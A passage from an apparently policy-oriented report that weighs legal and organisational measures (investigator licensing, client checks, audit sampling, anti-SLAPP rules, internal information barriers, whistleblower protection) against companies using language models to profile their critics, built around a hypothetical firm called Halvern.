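According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the definition of "investigation" was an obstacle to licensing in Britain in the 2000s, partly because reporters investigate people too. Privacy International would exempt journalists, lawyers, researchers and people who investigate only incidentally. Those exemptions are necessary, but companies could use them to evade licensing. v-Fluence published a newsletter, so it might have called itself a news organization, and Halvern could have its law firm order the profiles. Halvern's own staff would probably need no license at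 all, and a language model makes it easier for them to profile critics without hiring an outside firm.

British investigators can also join a data protection code, which the ICO announced in *New data protection code of conduct launched for UK private investigators* (2024). Rowe, in *GDPR accreditation*, reports that in December 2025 the regulator approved an independent body to monitor compliance. Because the code is voluntary, the firms most likely to abuse their skills are the least likely to sign up.

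### Checking clients and auditing products

A monitoring vendor could ask each client who will read the results, what they are for, and why the search includes particular people. It could then refuse a client whose list of "threats" contained only critics. Some governments already expect such checks when the danger comes from another state. Solicitors Journal's *In defence of the realm* describes British guidance from January 2025 for private security firms on the risks of working for hostile states.

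The spyware trade shows how such checks can fail. EU law requires export licenses for some surveillance technology, yet Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) concludes that the EU has failed to prevent exports to governments that violate human rights. The United States pressured vendors by banning federal agencies from buying risky commercial spyware and by imposing financial sanctions and visa restrictions, according to Deibert's *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026). Deibert adds that Immigration and Customs Enforcement has since signed contracts with spyware firms, which could help those firms sell to authoritarian governments.

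Clients can lie, and a vendor paid by the month has little reason to press them. Long checks could also leave a threatened employee without help for days, so a vendor would have to start urgent work before finishing its checks.

Audits would rely less on what clients say. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026) sets out California's plan for data brokers, which must undergo an independent audit every three years starting in January 2028. Tobin suggests that auditors compare a sample of "deleted" records with what the broker still holds.

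Lawmakers could extend this approach to monitoring products by requiring a log of who searched for whom and why. Suppose an auditor picks 50 of Halvern's searches at random and asks what threat justified each one. If one search in ten was aimed at a harmless critic, the chance that the sample includes at least one such search is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If only one in a hundred was, the chance falls to about 39%. Sampling is therefore likely to detect frequent misuse but can easily miss an isolated case, such as Halvern's interest in Cold Chain.

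The auditor would have to see the threatening post as well as the stated reason for a search. Newsrooms use monitoring products too, and the logs would show whom a reporter was investigating. An audit law would have to bar auditors from seeing those searches, or sources might stop talking to reporters.

### Wider protection from lawsuits

In 2022 the European Commission recommended that countries extend anti-SLAPP protection to domestic cases, which the EU directive leaves out. That extension would not protect critics against threatening letters or subpoenas in lawsuits to which they are not a party.

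California deals with one small part of this. A company suing in another state may subpoena a California internet service for an anonymous speaker's name. If the speaker gets the subpoena blocked and the company couldn't show a basic case, the company must pay the speaker's costs. A similar rule for all subpoenas to critics would have helped the nonprofits that OpenAI targeted, at least with the demands that had little to do with Elon Musk. It would not help Cold Chain if an agent worked out the name from the newsletter, without a subpoena.

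The deterrent effect of anti-SLAPP laws is hard to measure because nobody can count the lawsuits that companies decided not to bring. Early dismissal can also stop a person with a good claim before they have seen the evidence. California's legislature narrowed its anti-SLAPP law in 2003 after finding that it was open to abuse. If a critic sued over a published dossier, the firm that wrote it might even file an anti-SLAPP motion, arguing that the dossier was speech about a public issue.

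### Rules and witnesses inside the company

A company can limit its lawyers' and press officers' access to its security files without a new law. Under one such rule, anyone at Halvern could report a threat to the security team, but the team would share only what another department needed for safety. It would tell the press office when a protest starts. A lawyer who wanted a restraining order would get the relevant file, and the system would record the request.

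Investment banks have long used similar barriers between their analysts and their dealmakers, but there is no published evidence that such a barrier has protected a company's critics. At eBay, senior executives applied the pressure, so the rule needs someone outside management, such as an independent director, to review exceptions. A barrier that is too strict could be dangerous, because a press officer who recognizes an abusive caller's name may have information the security team needs.

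Rules also work better if employees can safely report violations. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of data protection law, so an employee in Lyon who reported Halvern's secret list should be protected from retaliation. Protection is less consistent in the United States, where keeping the list may be legal, so an employee who exposes it may not be reporting a violation. California's SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers at large AI companies, but it focuses on catastrophic risk.

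Insiders helped expose several of the older programs, but it is unclear whether legal protection influenced any of these insiders. A leaker could also publish a stalking victim's file, or spread the rumors that made a critic's file harmful. The EU directive reduces this risk because it generally protects people who go public only if they first reported to the company or authorities and the report failed, or if there is an emergency. However, if a manager gives the whole job to an agent, there may be no witness to protect.

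### Four kinds of user

The table assumes that lawmakers have adopted each measure in the form described above. The last column covers anyone who already intends to break the law, whichever model they use.

| Measure | Company using a hosted model | Vendor building on a hosted model | Organization running an open-weight model | Actor willing to break the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to people profiled | Works if enforced, because the duty comes with the file | Works, but vendor and client may each blame the other | Works equally well on paper, but with no provider to notice a breach | Fails: the actor stays silent |
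| Broker deletion | Partial: less to buy, but posts remain | Strong if the vendor is itself a broker; otherwise partial | Partial, for the same reason as with a hosted model | Partial: leaked copies remain |
| Licensing | Weak: in-house work is probably exempt | Strong if the regulator has money | Weak: no outside firm needed | Weak: TigerSwan allegedly worked without a license |
| Client checks | None, unless it also hires a vendor | Useful against obvious abuse | None: there is no vendor to ask questions | Weak: a front company can lie |
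| Logs and audits | Only if the law covers in-house tools | Strong against repeated misuse | Only if the law covers in-house tools, and the organization controls the logs | Fails: the actor deletes or forges them |
| Wider anti-SLAPP law | Works once it sues or sends a subpoena | Little: the client usually sues | Works once it sues or sends a subpoena | Blocks baseless suits, but not harassment |
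| Separate security files | Works if management accepts it | Little: the client decides who reads the results | Works if management accepts it | Fails: the leaders ignore it |
| Whistleblower protection | Useful if staff know | Useful, as staff may see many clients | Especially useful, since no provider is watching | Useful if anyone inside objects |

Seven of these measures work even if nobody knows which model the organization used, or whether it used one. Logs and audits are the exception, because an auditor has to find the system before checking its records. Halvern could also argue that a law covering only "AI monitoring products" didn't apply to it because its system was a spreadsheet with a few scripts.

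Against someone willing to break the law, most of the measures work only if someone detects the abuse, and the penalty may come very late. Deibert describes a case in which researchers in 2018 found spyware on the phones of a Saudi dissident in London. In January 2026, an English court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay him more than £3 million. Broker deletion, however, can work before anyone detects the abuse, because a lawbreaker can't buy an address that the broker no longer has.
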